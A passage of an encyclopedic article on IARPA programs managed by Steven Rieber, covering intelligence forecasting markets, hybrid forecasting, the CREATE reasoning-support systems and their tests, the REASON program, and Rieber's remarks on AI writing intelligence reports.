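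The market's accuracy relative to ordinary intelligence reports is disputed. Stastny and Lehner concluded in 2018 that the market was more accurate. They had five analysts read the reports and estimate the probabilities implied, because such reports rarely contain numerical probabilities. On average, the market's forecasts were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

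Mandel objected that this method may have measured the five readers more than the reports. The readers gave their own forecasts on each question before reading the report, and these correlated strongly with the probabilities they later attributed to it. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188. The forecasts they drew from the reports were less accurate, at 0.252.

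Stastny and Lehner's design cannot show whether the reports were really less accurate or only appeared so because readers added errors when they turned vague language into numbers. Mandel's analysis is a stronger objection to their other suggestion, that the market did well because it used the wisdom of crowds, since five people working separately did about as well. The market's traders also had the advantage of choosing their questions and updating their forecasts whenever they liked, while analysts usually work on assigned topics to a deadline. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts using their normal methods, with some of the analysts stating numerical probabilities from the start.

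Doubts about accuracy were only part of the reason the agencies made so little use of these forecasts. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or ACE, and sorted their explanations into five categories:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60 percent |
| Lack of interest, especially among decision-makers | 56 percent |
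| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48 percent |
| Difficulty of use | 8 percent |
| Lack of transparency | 8 percent |

Analysts had little to gain professionally from using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for getting them to do so. Some interviewees thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. One said that few important decisions depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 percent chance of happening. Many thought a senior official could change analysts' incentives by asking for the forecasts, and 60 percent favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports. Opponents of a requirement thought analysts would treat it as a formality.

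The interviewees had some connection to crowd forecasting, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most of their colleagues. Their interviews are better evidence of why interested people thought the effort had failed than of what typical analysts think. ACE's own methods had even less effect on reports than the market did. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training materials, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from ACE's polls in a finished report.

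Rieber acknowledged to Popular Science that some important questions are not precise enough to score, which helps explain policymakers' lack of interest. He gave the example of an ODNI threat assessment that predicted growing "friction" as China increased its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers care about friction, but nobody can say exactly when it has grown. A forecast also cannot explain why two countries might go to war or establish whether a country has a nuclear weapons program now.

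In 2026, IARPA's *About Us* credited ACE and the prediction market with launching an industry of superforecasting. That industry is mostly outside the intelligence agencies. RAND, for example, trains its researchers in forecasting and runs tournaments for them. The most accurate participant in one tournament says in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that he has not yet used the resulting forecasts directly in his research. The agencies may use crowd forecasts in classified work, but the market that made them available across the intelligence community has closed.

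### HFC, FOCUS and MOSAIC

The biography in The Sociable also credits Rieber with leading HFC, FOCUS and MOSAIC, but gives no dates. Another program manager, Seth Goldstein, ran HFC and FOCUS for much of their existence. He had been a technical adviser on ACE before he became a manager.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) combined human forecasts with statistical models. One aim was to direct people's attention to the parts of a problem where their judgment would help most. Goldstein presented the program to prospective teams in February 2016, and Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* quotes him as its manager when it launched in August 2017. He also ran a public contest alongside it. Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) reports that IARPA offered $250,000 in prizes and let contestants use any method. One question was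 how many missile tests North Korea would conduct in August 2019.

Goldstein was still managing HFC in September 2019, according to his official biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein*. The research ended in May 2020. If Rieber led HFC, he most likely did so in those last eight months. IARPA reports that the program's hybrid methods were 10 percent more accurate than a baseline system that used only human forecasts. This gain is much smaller than ACE's, but the two percentages have different baselines.

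FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) was about judging what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Intelligence agencies make such judgments whenever they draw lessons from a failure, because the claim that a different decision would have prevented it is about events that never happened. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* gives the example of how history would have gone if Hitler had been born a girl. Nobody can compute a Brier score for that forecast because there is no outcome to compare it with. Tetlock and Mellers formed a new team to compete in the program.

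Goldstein was managing FOCUS in September 2019, and by December 2020 IARPA listed it under Jeff Alstott. Rieber could have led it between those dates or afterwards. While Goldstein was running HFC, Rieber was working on CREATE, which extended crowdsourcing from forecasts to arguments.

The same list gives MOSAIC (Multimodal Objective Sensing to Assess Individuals with Context) under Rieber's name. This program was further from his earlier work than the others because it was about using sensors to assess workers, not forecasting world events.

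## CREATE and REASON: programs to improve analysts' reasoning

CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) began in January 2017, with Rieber as its program manager. He argued for it in ODNI's *To Improve Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (2017), saying that crowds had proved able to organize information on Wikipedia and to forecast in prediction markets and ACE. CREATE would combine crowds with structured techniques to improve reasoning on complex questions. He expected the results to be useful in science, law and policy as well as in intelligence.

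The program focused on the reasoning behind a judgment, which ACE's forecasts had left out. ODNI wanted systems that would help analysts explain how they reached a judgment, why they rejected plausible alternatives and what they still didn't know.

### The four systems

IARPA funded four teams, each led by a university. One of them, George Mason University (2017), received a contract worth $7.4 million. Boicu, Marcu and colleagues (2018), in *Co-Arg*, describe the four systems:

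| System | University | Approach | Intended team size in IARPA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWARM | Melbourne | Members write and discuss analyses on a shared platform | 24 |
| Co-Arg | George Mason | Members brainstorm together, then each builds a formal argument | Up to 12 |
| BARD | Monash | Members model causes and probabilities and work toward consensus | 12 |
| TRACE | Syracuse | Researchers test existing structured techniques to find the best | Users work alone |

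Boicu and colleagues, who built Co-Arg, illustrate it with an example in which a team must work out what happened to a canister of radioactive cesium-137 missing from a company in Maryland. Everyone first reads the problem alone, so that whoever starts the discussion doesn't frame it for the others. One member then suggests that the canister was stolen, misplaced or lost. Another rewords the first two explanations, rejects "lost" and adds that someone at the company may be using the canister without having checked it out.

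The members vote on the wording and sketch an argument for each answer. For theft, the argument is that a truck entered the site, someone took the canister from its locker, and the truck left with it. The members attach evidence for and against, such as a guard's report or security camera footage, and rate how credible each item is.

Each member then works alone. She breaks each answer into simpler claims until she can rate them directly from the evidence. The software combines her ratings and warns her of possible bias, for example if she has listed only evidence that favors theft. It then generates a structured report for her to edit.

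Co-Arg treats an argument as no stronger than its weakest part. For example, if a reliable source reports that a sect has a member with a chemistry degree, the report is very likely true. But the degree makes it only "likely" that the sect has the expertise to make chemical weapons, so Co-Arg rates that conclusion "likely."

This rule is easy to learn, but it can make a conclusion look stronger than it is. If the sect needs expertise, materials and money, and has an independent 65 percent chance of getting each, its chance of getting all three is about 27 percent. Co-Arg would still rate the combination "likely," which it defines as 55 to 70 percent.

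SWARM requires less of its users. In its method, called Contending Analyses, some team members write rival analyses of the same problem, and the team improves them and votes for the best. Other members can contribute by commenting, finding sources or editing, without writing a full report. Tim van Gelder, a SWARM researcher, told GCN (2017) that the main aim was a well-reasoned analysis, not consensus, and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement."

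### Testing the systems

IARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and Good Judgment Inc to test the systems independently. Volunteers were to receive a problem and choose one of the four systems or one of two control versions based on Google Docs. Even a completed test would have been hard to interpret, because people who chose a demanding system might already have been better reasoners.

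*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the testers ended the test early, without any statistically useful data, because so many volunteers dropped out of all four systems. The volunteers had received no significant pay. The published evidence for CREATE's systems therefore comes from the teams that built them.

Korb and colleagues, who developed BARD, expected this outcome and ran their own experiment with paid participants. BARD users build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and tables give the probability of each effect given its causes. When a user enters new evidence, the software updates all the other probabilities.

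This helps with problems that people tend to get wrong. Suppose a lawn can be wet only because of rain or a sprinkler, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of having wet it. Seeing the wet lawn raises the probability that the sprinkler ran to about 59 percent. Learning that it rained should bring the probability back to 30 percent, because the rain fully explains the wet lawn, but people struggle to make this adjustment. One of the experiment's problems, Kernel Error, has this structure. Another, Cyberattack, involves pieces of evidence that are not independent, like two medical tests of the same type that may share the same errors.

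The researchers randomly assigned 256 people, recruited mainly through Monash University, to the two conditions. In one, 198 people formed 25 teams that used BARD. In the other, 58 people worked alone with Google's office software, after training in good reasoning and in pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Markers gave points for each correct answer and for each relevant observation in the explanation. These were the average scores:

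| Problem | Points available | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

On the three problems, the BARD teams outscored the individuals by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. IARPA used a similar measure for its CREATE targets, which were 0.25 for the first phase, 0.5 for the second and 1.0 for the third. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 1.0 would put the average BARD report above about 84 percent of the individuals' reports.

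These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of having about five active people on each problem. Korb and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that groups using Google Docs would have done as well. They had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, in which individuals used BARD without the group features. That effect was 0.8, which is still large and is better evidence for the software itself.

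It is less clear that BARD would help with real intelligence questions. The researchers chose problems that suit Bayesian networks and gave participants the necessary probabilities, whereas an analyst studying a foreign government would have to estimate them. The participants were not analysts, and about half dropped out despite being paid, at similar rates in both conditions.

The Melbourne team tested SWARM on professional analysts. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* compares reports that groups of analysts wrote on the platform with reports they produced using their organizations' normal methods and tools. *The SWARM Platform*, by Hunt Lab, the Melbourne group that developed the platform, reports an improvement of more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions" in first-phase testing. A comparison with analysts' normal methods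 is close to what Rieber and Thomason called for in 2005, although they would presumably have wanted independent researchers to repeat it.

SWARM was the only system to advance to the second phase. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* sets out a 4.5-year plan with phases of 23, 17 and 14 months. But the program ended in February 2020, after about three years, so it never reached the third phase.

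IARPA's *CREATE* describes how about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities used the SWARM platform in April 2020 to analyze ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. They finished their report, "Roadmap to Recovery," in three weeks and delivered it to the health minister. The project showed that a large group could use SWARM to meet a deadline, but there was no comparison group to test whether SWARM improved the report.

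### Measuring the quality of reasoning

Korb and colleagues could score reports against a list of correct answers because they had designed the problems. Few intelligence questions come with such a list, and detailed scoring by hand is slow and raters often disagree.

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tried something simpler as part of the SWARM project. They showed raters two arguments side by side and asked which was better justified. The 279 arguments came from teams that had worked on 17 problems, from logic puzzles to identifying where someone took a photograph. The raters were 218 online workers and a small group of experts who had taught logic. Guessing would give 50 percent on either measure:

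| | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 71 percent | 81 percent |
| Chose the argument for the more accurate answer | 62 percent | 74 percent |

The method is quick and clearly better than chance, but experts preferred the argument for the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since a good argument can lead to a wrong answer.

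*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the data, reports a more worrying result. On a probability problem that only 7 percent of the teams' answers got right, experts chose the argument closer to the correct answer 45 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Raters may be least useful when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and an intelligence agency would most need their help in those cases.

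In late 2021 IARPA asked outside researchers for better ways to measure reasoning in analytic reports and named Rieber as the contact. It wanted methods that would work on real political, military and economic questions, including those whose answers may never be known. It was less interested in artificial problems that supply all the relevant information, the kind CREATE's researchers had mostly used. It also asked how a method would distinguish good reasoning from good writing. IARPA intended to use the answers to help plan how to evaluate a possible new program.

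### REASON

IARPA announced REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) in late 2022, again with Rieber as program manager. It aimed to build software that would comment on an analyst's draft report at the press of a button. Unlike CREATE's systems, which required people to learn a method, join a team or both, REASON was meant to fit into the way analysts already work. This would avoid a complaint Rieber had often heard, that structured techniques take too much time.

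IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to an automated grammar checker that looks at evidence and reasoning instead of grammar. The analyst would still write the report, and the software's comments would point out relevant evidence she had missed, including evidence against her conclusion, and identify strengths and weaknesses in her reasoning. According to HSToday, the program defines weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to support a judgment or contains logical flaws.

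Rieber gave DefenseScoop the example of an analyst who finishes a draft and thinks she has covered everything. She asks for comments, and the software points to a report she hadn't realized was relevant, which contains evidence against her claim. She then lowers the confidence she assigned to her judgment.

How far she should lower her estimate depends on how much better the new evidence fits the alternative. If she gave her claim an 80 percent chance, the odds were 4 to 1 in its favor. If the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

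Lower confidence is not always an improvement. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis that found intelligence forecasts were already underconfident, and software that mostly found contrary evidence could make them more so. Rieber said the software might also point out evidence that supports the analyst's judgment. That would reduce the risk if the software found both kinds of evidence equally well.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) presents the program as a way to avoid failures like the one over Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Nearly all the intelligence about them came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence that he was a fabricator. REASON could have helped if the contrary evidence was in a database and analysts had overlooked it. It would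 have helped less where people saw the evidence but dismissed it or failed to pass it on.

IARPA planned two phases, of 24 and 18 months, and planned for an independent team to test whether the software led to better reports. It expected to fund several approaches, but the research teams would not compete with one another. The skills it asked for included applied epistemology, informal logic, argumentation and philosophy of language, alongside psychology, language processing and software engineering.

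### Rieber's statements about AI

Rieber's comments on AI date from the launch of REASON and are mostly about what the program could achieve. In an article published on January 25, 2023, IARPA quoted him as saying that AI was advanced enough for REASON to stand "a very good chance of becoming a reality," but also warned that success was not guaranteed.

Shortly before IARPA briefed prospective teams on January 11, 2023, Rieber told DefenseScoop that REASON's task was harder than checking grammar, because no formal rules govern evidence and logic in real-life reasoning about complex issues. For example, no rule determines how strongly a chemistry degree supports the claim that a sect can make chemical weapons.

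DefenseScoop also asked whether REASON might be a step toward AI that could write full intelligence reports by itself, more accurately and faster than people. Rieber said this was "still a long way off." He said that even the most advanced writing systems still made glaring errors, and that AI would need extraordinary ability to compete with analysts, who are experts and may have studied a subject for years.

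He also thought it was good that REASON did not aim to automate reports. Software that writes them would have to be almost perfect, because a mistake could mislead national security officials. An analyst can ignore a bad comment from REASON.

About three years later, in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved in writing it. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare their drafts with the agency's standards, and that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

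Rieber was wrong about how soon AI would write a report on its own if three years does not count as "a long way off." It is unclear whether he was wrong about the harder part of the question, reports more accurate than an expert's, because the CIA has not published the report or any comparison with its analysts' work. His forecast had no date or probability, so nobody can score it the way ACE scored its volunteers' forecasts.

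*GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool of the kind REASON was meant to produce. It uses language models to find evidence bearing on competing judgments and shows how each piece relates to them. In one demonstration, it uses five public assessments to compare two opposing judgments about the supply chain for rare-earth magnets. Much of the evidence describes problems that both judgments take for granted, so it gives little reason to prefer either one. An analyst could easily have mistaken that evidence for support for her own view. The demonstration does not test whether analysts who use the tool write better reports.

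REASON's independent testers were supposed to answer that question. Proposals were due in May 2023, so if work began later that year, the planned 42 months would end in the first half of 2027. IARPA has not publicly named the teams it funded, released any results or said whether the program is still running. There is also no public confirmation that Rieber still works at IARPA.
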